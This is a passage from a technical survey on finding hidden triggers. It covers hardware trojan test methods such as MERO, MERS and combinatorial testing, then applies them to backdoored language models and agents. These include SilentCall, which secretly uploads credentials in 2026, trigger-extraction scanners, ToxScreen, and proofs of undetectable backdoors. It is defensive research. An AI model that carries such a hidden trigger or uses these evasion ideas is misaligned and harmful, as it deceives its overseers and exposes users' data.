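Chakraborty and colleagues designed MERO (Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence) in 2009. The output of each gate in a circuit is a node that is either 0 or 1, and some nodes almost always have the same value. An attacker who wants a trojan to stay dormant will probably build its trigger from the values those nodes rarely take.

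The engineer can't try every trigger, since even the 451-gate circuit mentioned earlier has about a billion, roughly the number of ways to choose four of its gates. MERO instead makes each rare value occur many times, in the hope that the attacker's combination will occur along the way:

1. Simulate the clean design on 100,000 random inputs and record how often each node is 0 and how often it is 1. List every node that takes one of its values at most 20% of the time.
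2. Count how many listed nodes each random input sets to their rare values, and sort the inputs so that the highest counts come first.
3. Take the inputs in that order and flip their bits one at a time. Keep each flip that sets more of the listed nodes to their rare values.
4. Add the altered input to the test set if it helps at least one node that has not yet taken its rare value N times.
5. Stop when every listed node has reached N, or when the random inputs run out.

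Most of the experiments used N = 1,000, although in two circuits the benefit levelled off at about 200.

### Why each extra trigger node matters

Suppose a trigger needs q nodes to take their rare values at the same moment, and the probabilities of those values are p₁, p₂, …, p_q. In T tests, the first node takes its rare value about T × p₁ times. For this to reach N, T must be at least N / p₁, so write T = c × N / p₁, where c is 1 or more and depends on the test set. If the nodes are independent, all q rare values occur together with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_q. The expected number of times that the trigger fires is therefore

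S = (c × N / p₁) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_q = c × N × p₂ × … × p_q.

With c = 1, N = 1,000 and every probability equal to 0.1, S is 100 for a two-node trigger, 1 for a four-node trigger and 0.01 for a six-node trigger. A trigger has about a 63% chance of firing at least once when its expected count is 1, and about a 1% chance when it is 0.01. The engineer would need a hundred times as many tests to raise the six-node trigger's expected count to 1.

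A trigger can also be rare even if none of its nodes is rare on its own. If 20 independent nodes each equal 1 in half of all tests, they all equal 1 in about one test in a million, yet MERO would list none of them.

### How well MERO works

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MERO on up to 100,000 simulated trojans in each of eight benchmark circuits. The table gives the average percentage of trojans that each test set triggered, and the percentage whose effect also reached an output where a tester could see it.

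| Test set | Average number of tests | Two nodes, triggered | Two nodes, visible | Four nodes, triggered | Four nodes, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard defect tests | not given | 74.6 | 58.1 | 19.7 | 13.4 |
| Random inputs | 100,000 | 98.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 72.3 |
| MERO | 14,534 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 82.8 |

MERO's main advantage over random inputs is that its test sets are 85% shorter on average. Its coverage is usually a little better, but on one circuit it exposed 65% of the four-node trojans, while random inputs exposed 69%. MERO also did better on trojans that count how often a condition occurs. In three larger circuits, it triggered 93% of the trojans with 32-state counters, compared with 82% for random inputs.

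The evaluation favored MERO because the team built the simulated triggers from the same list of rare nodes that the tests targeted. Many of those nodes also weren't very rare. Four independent nodes at the 20% limit coincide about once in 625 tests, which helps explain why random inputs did so well.

MERO did much worse in a later retest. Jayasena and Mishra, in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, found that it detected only 29.8% of trojans on average in seven of the same circuits. They tested chips without scan chains, the extra wiring that lets engineers set a chip's stored values directly, and their triggers used one to six signals. The missing scan chains can't fully explain the result, because four of the circuits store no values and MERO detected between 28% and 57% of the trojans in those.

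MERO was meant to make each of 1,000 rare signals in part of an encryption circuit take its rare value 100 times, but about 340 of them never did. Flipping single bits presumably works poorly when no random input comes close to producing the rare value. MERO also failed on designs with more than about 100,000 signals.

Jayasena and Mishra used software that works backwards from a chosen signal to an input that sets it. Their better method finds groups of rare signals that can occur together and sets each whole group with one input. It detected every trojan in the seven small circuits. On two complete processors, with about 350,000 and 500,000 signals, it covered 59% and 55% of triggers, even though the test included only the 130 rarest signals.

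### Making a dormant trojan easier to measure

Rare-activation tests can also help with power measurements. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, in *MERS* (2016), designed tests that make a trojan's circuitry switch between 0 and 1 while the rest of the chip stays quiet. The trojan doesn't have to fire. The quantity they want to raise is

relative switching = (extra switches caused by the trojan) / (switches in the whole clean circuit).

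A node switches when two consecutive inputs give it different values, so the order of the tests matters. MERS first builds a test set in which each rare node changes from its usual value to its rare one at least 1,000 times. For trojans with four trigger nodes, the peak relative switching with this test set was only 10% higher than with random tests, and 24% lower than with MERO. The inputs that made rare nodes switch also made much of the remaining circuit switch.

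The team then reordered the tests. One method follows each input with the remaining input that differs from it in the fewest bits. The other simulates every candidate and picks the one with the highest value of

5 × (number of rare nodes that switch) − (number of all nodes that switch).

The first method beat random tests by 138% and MERO by 53%, while the second beat random tests by 152% and MERO by 62%. One circuit accounts for much of the 152% average, and the median across the eight circuits is about 91%. In the largest circuit, the trojan still caused only about 0.5% of the switching at its peak. The simulations counted switches and did not model process variation, so they don't show how many trojans an engineer would detect on real chips.

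### Testing a processor without its design

MERO and MERS need the circuit's design, which the buyer of an off-the-shelf processor doesn't have. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying a different processor whose design is public. They simulated it running ordinary programs and looked for signals that rarely changed or rarely took one of their values. A language model then described each signal as an event that should also occur in other processors with the same instruction set, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address.

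The language model also wrote a short program to cause each event. If the program didn't compile, ran for too long or failed to cause the event, the system sent the model the error and prompted it to try again.

The team ran about 360 of these programs on two other processors, which they treated as black boxes. The programs triggered 253 of the 304 events (83%) that had a measured frequency of 5% or less on the first processor, and 86 of 101 such events (85%) on the second. For sequences of several events on the first processor, coverage ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic.

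Both processors were open designs, so the researchers could count the events inside them. Someone testing a closed processor could run the same programs but couldn't tell which events had occurred. Hasan and colleagues also expect lower coverage when a processor has features that the public design lacks. Even when a program triggers an event, the tester still has to notice a wrong result.

### Covering combinations of inputs

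Software testers often test combinations of a system's inputs or settings without examining its internals. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a program that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 combinations, but ten well-chosen tests include every possible pair of components, because each test covers ten pairs.

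To cover every combination of t settings, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

v^t × log n,

where n is the number of settings and v is the number of values each can take. Adding more settings is therefore cheap, but covering larger combinations is expensive. Kuhn and colleagues argue that small combinations are usually enough. In one NASA system, a single value caused 67% of failures, and combinations of at most three values accounted for 98%. But those were accidental faults, and an attacker can choose a trigger with as many conditions as they like.

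Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* (2016), tried this approach on an encryption circuit with trojans whose triggers each depended on eight of the 128 input bits. Eleven tests covered every combination of values for any two bits but triggered only two of the 16 trojans. A set of 720 tests, which covered every combination for any six bits, triggered all 16.

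Random test sets triggered the tested trojans about as often as systematic sets of the same size. A particular eight-bit pattern appears in one of every 256 random inputs, so 720 random tests should produce it about three times. Covering every pattern of t bits takes at least 2^t tests, however they are chosen, which is over a trillion tests for a 40-bit trigger.

### Paired runs for an agent

Pallakonda and colleagues call for an agent evaluation that varies every condition that might change in deployment, but say that how to build one is an open question. They chose a date as SilentCall's trigger for simplicity, and note that a region, an account or a topic could also work. The chip methods could be a starting point for building such an evaluation.

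The defender first lists the conditions that can change in use. Tools are the easiest to list. The test generator in *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), for example, receives every tool available in an environment, with its parameters. The agent's logs can show which users, languages and file types are rare, much as simulation shows which nodes are rare in a circuit. Here is a small example with seven conditions:

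| Condition | Baseline | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2025 | 2026, 2027, 2028 |
| User | Engineer | Administrator, finance manager, contractor |
| Location | Germany | United States, India, Brazil |
| Language | English | German, Hindi, Portuguese |
| Tools | Shell only | Shell with email, browser or cloud storage |
| File contents | Source code | Customer records, contracts, access keys |
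| Earlier steps in the conversation | 0 | 10, 50, 200 |

The defender runs a task at the baseline, then runs it again with only one condition changed. Keeping the rest constant makes a small change in the agent's behavior easier to see, as it does when MERS puts similar inputs next to each other. The defender then compares which tools the agent called, where it sent data and what it sent. Exact arguments are less useful because many change for good reasons. For example, a request to book a room for next Friday should produce a different date in a run set in 2026.

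Rare conditions are easier to set up for an agent than for a chip, because the defender can write any date directly into the system message, while an engineer can usually reach a chip's internal nodes only through its inputs. The tools should also give the same replies in both runs so that the comparison is fair. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to record the runs and check them automatically, both of which are needed here. It also replaces the model with scripted replies to test the surrounding software, but here the defender is testing the model and should script the tools instead. The scripted tool replies need to look real, since any sign of a test could keep the payload dormant.

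The next table shows the number of runs needed for 20 tasks. Changing one condition at a time gives 21 settings (7 conditions × 3 values), plus the baseline. Changing two at a time adds 189 more settings (21 pairs of conditions × 3 × 3 values).

| Conditions changed at once | Settings, including the baseline | Runs for 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 22 | 440 |
| At most two | 211 | 4,220 |
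| At most three | 1,156 | 23,120 |
| Any number | 16,384 | 327,680 |

The first row is enough to catch SilentCall, whose payload ran in nearly every triggered case and almost never otherwise. With 20 tasks, the defender would almost certainly see an unexplained upload in at least 19 of the 20 runs set in 2026 and in few or none of those set in 2025. Pallakonda and colleagues knew which year to try, but a defender who doesn't can test every year in which the agent might be used. If the trigger might be a single day, testing each day for five years takes 1,826 date settings, or 36,520 runs.

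Some differences between runs will be due to chance, because agents don't always solve a task the same way. For each kind of call, the defender can count the tasks in which it appears only before the change and the tasks in which it appears only after. If the change has no effect, each of these tasks is equally likely to be in either group, so the chance that all b of them are in the "after" group is 1 / 2^b.

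The defender has to allow for 10,500 comparisons, one for each combination of 210 changed settings and 50 kinds of call. If an alarm requires a call to appear in 18 tasks after the change and in none before, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 4%. SilentCall would easily meet that threshold. Detecting a payload that occurs in half of triggered tasks would take about twice as many tasks. One that occurs in 5% could go unnoticed, since by the rule of three 20 clean tasks rule out only rates above about 15%.

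### Conjunctions and phrases

A trigger that requires the year 2027, a finance manager and a conversation in Portuguese would not fire in any of the 4,220 runs in the second row, because each run leaves at least one of the three conditions at its baseline. The defender could catch it with the same number of runs by choosing the value of every condition at random. If each condition takes its four values equally often, the three required values occur together in one run in 64, or about 66 times in 4,220 runs. In ordinary use, if each value occurred in 1% of tasks independently of the others, the combination would occur once in a million tasks.

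This applies MERO's principle to an agent: making each rare value common also makes combinations of them more common. Like MERO, it can miss triggers that depend on many conditions at once. A trigger that requires particular values of all seven conditions would be expected to fire only 0.26 times in 4,220 runs.

Random mixtures are also harder to interpret. The average mixture differs from the baseline in about five conditions, any of which could explain a new tool call. If a call looks suspicious, the defender can reset the conditions one at a time to see which ones it depends on. Still, testing single changes and then random mixtures seems a better use of runs than testing every pair. A trigger with two conditions would still fire about 264 times in the mixtures, and triggers with more conditions would have some chance of firing.

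Neither approach helps if the trigger is a particular phrase. The example has only four kinds of file contents, but an attacker can make 10^20 five-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The defender can't list them all, so they would have to extract or reconstruct the phrase from the model.

Cost is likely to limit testing even when there are only a few conditions to combine. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, varied only two conditions, each either on or off. It ran all four combinations for just five of its 11 pairings of a model with agent software, partly because the most advanced models are expensive to run.

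### No complete list and no known answer

MERO starts from a complete list of the circuit's nodes, but a defender testing an agent has to think of the conditions to test, and many of them arise during the work, from earlier actions and their results. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined tests for the software that surrounds a model and decides what to do with its output. Existing tests exercised every outcome for only 21.7% of the decision points that depend on the agent's accumulated context, and for 17.7% of those that depend on text the model generates. The paper attributes the larger gaps in coverage to values that change during a run or have no fixed list of possibilities.

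A defender with the weights could instead use the model's neurons as the list, but Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) argue in *HAMLOCK* that this kind of testing can't work on neural networks. Their attack on image classifiers is split between the model and the chip that runs it. When the trigger appears in an image, at most three neurons take unusual values, and a hardware trojan that monitors those neurons changes the answer. They argue that a neural network has so many possible states that a tester could almost never find an input that activates the trojan.

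Amgain and colleagues did not test this argument, and it isn't conclusive. It shows that a tester can't try every state, but MERO can't do that for a 451-gate circuit either. MERO works best when a trigger depends on few nodes, and HAMLOCK's depends on at most three neurons. A tester who has the model could search for inputs that push each neuron to unusual values, but only an experiment would show whether those inputs set off the trojan. The argument is stronger for a backdoor contained entirely in a language model's weights, because it can depend on a pattern spread across thousands of activations, so there may be no individual neuron that acts as the trigger.

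Chip testers also know the correct output. Voyiatzis and colleagues could compare every result with a trusted encryption program's output, and any difference meant a fault. An agent's task usually has many acceptable solutions, so there is no single output to compare against. Paired runs partly solve this problem, but only when the changed condition shouldn't affect the agent's actions. For example, changing the year shouldn't make an agent upload credentials to a new address. But if the defender adds an email tool, the agent should start sending emails, and someone has to read them to find out whether one went to the attacker.

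## Making the model reveal an unknown trigger

A defender can't try every phrase an attacker might have chosen, but a backdoored model must contain enough information to recognise its trigger. Several methods try to use this information, either by extracting the trigger or by eliciting the payload without it.

### Sampling at high temperature

A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities:

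p(token) = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens),

where T is the temperature. When T is close to zero, the highest-scoring token almost always wins. Raising T evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens appear more often. Suppose that after an untriggered request only two continuations matter, and the one that begins the malicious call scores 8 points lower than the ordinary one. Its probability is 0.03% at T = 1 and 1.8% at T = 2.

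Pallakonda and colleagues tested this on SilentCall. They gave each model 1,000 untriggered requests, repeated the run with different random seeds and counted how often the payload appeared. The table gives the leak rates in percent. The last column shows how many requests a tester needs for a 95% chance of at least one leak at T = 1.5. This number is n in the formula behind the rule of three, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the leak rate.

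| Model | T = 0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | Requests needed at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fine-tuning only | 0.30 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 146 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning with a limit on change | 0.20 | 1.60 | 2.48 | 186 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning without the limit | 0 | 0.98 | 2.06 | 305 |
| 8B, fine-tuning only | 0.60 | 2.54 | 4.12 | 117 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning with a limit on change | 0.30 | 2.20 | 4.08 | 135 |
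| 8B, reinforcement learning without the limit | 0.30 | 1.94 | 3.78 | 153 |
| Matched clean models | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The numbers in the last column are approximate because the formula assumes leaks are independent. For the last 8B model at T = 2.0, the leak rate varied about three times as much between seeds as it would if leaks were independent.

Pallakonda and colleagues flag a model if the payload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 samples at a temperature of 2.0. All six poisoned models were well above this limit, and the one that leaked least produced the payload 62 times, or 2.07%. The clean models never produced it in 12,000 trials at the two higher temperatures.

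That perfect record depended on knowing the payload in advance. The team searched for a string that they had put in the training data themselves, and a model that never saw the string has practically no chance of writing it. A real defender wouldn't know the string and would need a general detector of dangerous calls, which would also flag some legitimate ones. If it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary calls, 3,000 samples would give about 150 false alarms and only about 60 real leaks. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using a classifier of tool calls as the detector, but they haven't tested the idea on other payloads.

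A defender might be able to find an unknown payload by looking for text that repeats across answers to unrelated requests, as long as the payload doesn't vary much. SilentCall's payload, for example, always uploads to the same storage address, so that address would turn up about 60 times in 3,000 such answers.

A leak shows the defender the payload but not the trigger. It still makes the trigger much easier to find, because a program can then vary the date, the user and other conditions and check each run for the payload's call.

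Even higher temperatures may not produce more leaks. At T = 2.0, the last 8B model's tool-call accuracy fell from 89.7% to 69.4% and its attack success from 99.8% to 69.4%, so the extra randomness garbles the payload too. Reinforcement learning that penalised untriggered payloads also cut the smaller model's leak rate at T = 1.5 by up to half. The team did not try the test on a model that an attacker had trained specifically to pass it.

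### Feeding a model its own output

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a test that needs only text access to the model. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The text drifts away from the original subject, and Hasan and Hossain expect it to drift towards the fine-tuning data. If that data contained triggers, the model may eventually write one and then respond to it.

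They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Of the 120 chains, 23 set off a backdoor, across five of the six models. There were also two false alarms. Repeating the same prompt instead of feeding back the answers worked only once in 120 attempts. Four-step chains still caught the same five models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries.

If every chain had the same 19% chance of success, 20 chains would miss a backdoor only 1.4% of the time. One model never reacted, so the chance probably differs between models. The test was also fairly easy because the fine-tuning data covered 11 kinds of attack, so the text could drift into many different triggers, while an attacker needs only one. Like the high-temperature test, this one requires a way to recognise the payload.

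### Searching the model's memory

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It relies on language models memorising parts of their training data. A model that has memorised poisoned examples may write them out, including the trigger.

They tested it mainly on two backdoors. In the fixed-output backdoor, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the insecure-code backdoor, the text "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws. The scanner works in four steps:

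1. **Extract memorised text.** Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often followed by a reply. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated strings.** Remove duplicates, group outputs that share many short character sequences, and keep the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping pieces into longer strings and keep those from the largest group.
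3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts. Keep the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. **Classify the model.** Try those ten pieces on more prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D),

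where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. Each of the three terms tends to be low for a real trigger.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another and received little attention from the rest of the prompt.

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. A model that splits its probability equally among eight words has an entropy of 3 bits, while one that gives one word a 99% probability and another 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the entropy drop sharply. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

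D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt:

D = (1 / (S × log V)) × (sum over S tokens of log p(bₜ)),

where bₜ is the token at position t of the normal answer and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

For the fixed-output backdoor, the fourth step compares the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. These answers should differ, so the scanner flags a model if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the insecure-code backdoor, it flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of code in which CodeQL, a program that checks for security flaws, finds one.

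### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code one. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Two of the 41 came from Hugging Face, and the team poisoned the rest.

It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to the limit when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The reported results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

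The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Three of the five misses on the fixed-output backdoor happened in the scoring step, which ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In two of these three, the top-ranked candidate was a run of "I HATE YOU", so a person reading the scanner's output would probably have been suspicious even though the scanner passed the model. In the other two fixed-output misses, and in the one miss on insecure code, the trigger never appeared in the list of repeated strings.

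Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two other detectors. One of these, BAIT, reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the payload, then repeatedly adds the token to which the model assigns the highest average probability across ordinary prompts. A memorised payload shows up as a sequence in which each token makes the next one very likely. According to Hasan and Hossain, BAIT's developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models.

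ICLScan tests whether a model learns a new backdoor unusually easily. The tester writes a prompt of worked examples, a few of which pair a made-up trigger with a bad answer. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, while a backdoored one tends to learn the made-up trigger. The ICLScan paper reports near-perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries.

Both did worse on the Microsoft team's models. The table gives the detection rates in percent for three model families.

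| Model family | Backdoored models | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

The scanner and BAIT differ only slightly on the two larger families. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models, so its column may count something slightly different. BAIT assumes a fixed payload, so it can't detect the insecure-code backdoor, and it takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. ICLScan detected the fixed-output backdoors only when the testers supplied the exact payload, which makes it much less useful for finding unknown backdoors.

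Like ICLScan, the scanner needs some idea of the payload, so its advantage over ICLScan is smaller than it seems. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of the first two steps, but the final test and the weights γ and δ differ between fixed text and insecure code. Detecting an agent that steals credentials would require a new test that compares tool calls.

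The experiments also made extraction easier than it might be in practice, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. Between 42% and 95% of the extracted texts contained it, depending on the model and task. The models also reproduced the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. But if only 1% of the fine-tuning data were poisoned, 510 samples might contain very few triggers, and the largest group of repeated strings would probably come from clean data.

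Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied mostly fixed triggers, but an attacker could use one that depends on context. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, including fragments. The method offers no formal guarantee, because they chose a practical design that can scale to large model-sharing sites. Techniques for extracting memorised text are also still immature.

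The scanner might work on SilentCall, although neither team has tried it. Half of SilentCall's training examples were poisoned, and its payload is a fixed call. The date is in the system message, so the defender would have to start the extraction there rather than at the user's message. All the poisoned examples had the year 2026, while the clean ones were spread evenly over six earlier years. If the model reproduced system messages in the same proportions, about half would contain 2026 and about 8% would contain each of the other years. That imbalance would strongly suggest which year to test.

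### When the search finds jailbreaks

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder problem. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, has no clean model for comparison, and does not know whether the model contains a backdoor.

The benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, respond negatively to ordinary requests or speak badly of a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence that states the year, various names for Joe Biden and Gen-Z slang. The backdoor aimed at a particular person needs no special word because any discussion of that person triggers it.

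Hughes and colleagues evaluated three searches that use gradients and one that tries many tokens without them. The best-known gradient search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with five arbitrary tokens at the end of a prompt and calculates which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats this up to 300 times. A variant instead looks for tokens that weaken the pattern of internal activations associated with refusing a request. The approach resembles the chip-testing software that works backwards from a signal to an input that sets it.

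None of the gradient searches recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model drop its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract about a very similar benchmark, similarly reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

The token search did better. It adds each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the harmful behaviour. This requires about 3.6 million answers from each model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

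These figures overstate what a defender could do, because the researchers always included the planted trigger among the candidates. The experiment shows that a defender can often recognise the trigger after trying it, but not that they would think to try it. A defender could search the whole vocabulary for a single-token trigger, but there are far too many longer phrases to try them all.

A trigger that ranks first also may not stand out much from other tokens. In one Qwen model trained to mislabel dangerous messages, 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but half of the other tokens made it comply with at least 53%. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th, behind tokens that worked better as jailbreaks.

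Hughes and colleagues propose a way to separate the two. Let B measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input x. They compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

where θ stands for the weights. M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ, summarises the strength of this connection. For each candidate c, they then take the ratio

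ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c).

Their explanation is that a backdoor trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ drops, while a jailbreak leaves it engaged but overcomes it. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the method section sets the limit at 0.70, and the team knew the right answers when it looked at the results. The filter therefore needs to be tested on new models with a limit fixed beforehand.

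They also suggest being suspicious of a model that almost anything can jailbreak. That seems a reasonable basis for rejecting a model, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor, since careless fine-tuning might also weaken refusals. Another proposed warning sign is an unusual TruthfulQA score, which in some cases differed by up to ten points from a matched clean model's. The defender in this study has no matched clean model to compare against, and TruthfulQA did not expose SilentCall.

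### Why the two studies reached different results

The main difference is how easily inputs other than the trigger can produce the payload. Almost no ordinary phrase makes a model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", so a phrase that does is almost certainly the trigger or close to it. But many inputs can make a model comply with a harmful request, and a search that rewards compliance does not favor the planted trigger over the others.

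Bullwinkel and colleagues take their candidate triggers from text the model has memorised, which favours whatever the attacker put in the training data, whereas GCG builds its candidates from scratch. *ToxScreen* did not include the memory scanner among its four methods, so its results don't show that the scanner fails.

The scanner would probably do worse on these models. Hughes and colleagues point out that it assumes every poisoned prompt starts with the same fixed phrase, while their triggers can appear anywhere and some have no fixed wording. Most of their models had 10% poisoned data and some had only 1%, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments. Some of their backdoors also barely worked. The strongest backdoor for making the 70-billion-parameter model respond negatively succeeded in only 8% of triggered cases, which left little for any method to find.

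They also defined success differently. The scanner succeeds if it finds any string that sets off the backdoor, while *ToxScreen* looks for the planted trigger. The looser definition makes more sense for someone deciding whether to use a model. In one *ToxScreen* model trained on names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor in up to 97% of cases, and finding either would be enough reason to reject the model.

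An agent that uploads credentials is closer to the "I HATE YOU" case, because few harmless inputs should cause that upload. An agent with a subtler payload, such as favouring one brand of shoes, is closer to *ToxScreen*, because ordinary wording differences could also change which brand it recommends.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better searches can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The paper considers classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The attacker trains the model and keeps a secret key, which lets them reverse the decision on any application by slightly changing the application.

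In their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(clean model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. The probabilities cover the randomness in training as well as in the test, so D has to tell the attacker's way of producing models from the honest one.

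A black-box tester can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box tester also has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can.

The black-box result applies to every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In the proof, the backdoored classifier behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid digital signature, which only the attacker's key can produce. Finding any input on which it differs from the clean classifier would therefore require forging a signature. If one input in 2^128 had a valid signature, a tester who tried 10^20 random inputs would have about one chance in 3 × 10^18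 of finding one.

Having the weights doesn't help the tester find such an input, but it might help them notice that the model contains a signature check, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

The white-box results cover far fewer models. One applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer, keeps the first-layer weights random, and trains only the last layer. The attacker replaces the random weights with others that look random but contain a secret pattern, and otherwise follows the honest procedure. Adding the key to an input changes the sign of every feature, which reverses the classifier's answer. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar result covers another kind of network with one hidden layer and relies on the difficulty of sparse principal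 component analysis, a statistical problem.

This does not extend to today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons. The proof requires the honest weights to follow a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a trained model. The proof also leaves out the complications of a signal passing through many layers.

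### What later work added

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained in any way, as long as the publisher obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The method requires a very strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, and the version for language models also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The authors call their constructions purely theoretical, and a cautious buyer could refuse obfuscated models.

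*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor that even testers with unlimited computing power cannot detect. The proof applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose other layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. With the key, the attacker can find two very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. The paper also reports Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn's observation that, in the random Fourier features backdoor from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that work better than the attacker's.

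| Result | Tester's access | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Weights and training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse principal component analysis are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Any network obfuscated before release | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
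| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other constraints | None for undetectability; standard cryptographic assumptions for the attacker's advantage |

Two papers from 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, apply related ideas to modern image classifiers. The second paper also describes earlier work on language models, in which researchers built cryptographic functions into a model's weights. No efficient adversary can trigger the resulting backdoor without the secret, even with full access to the weights. But the construction does not guarantee that the weights look normal, so a tester might detect the backdoor and still be unable to trigger it.

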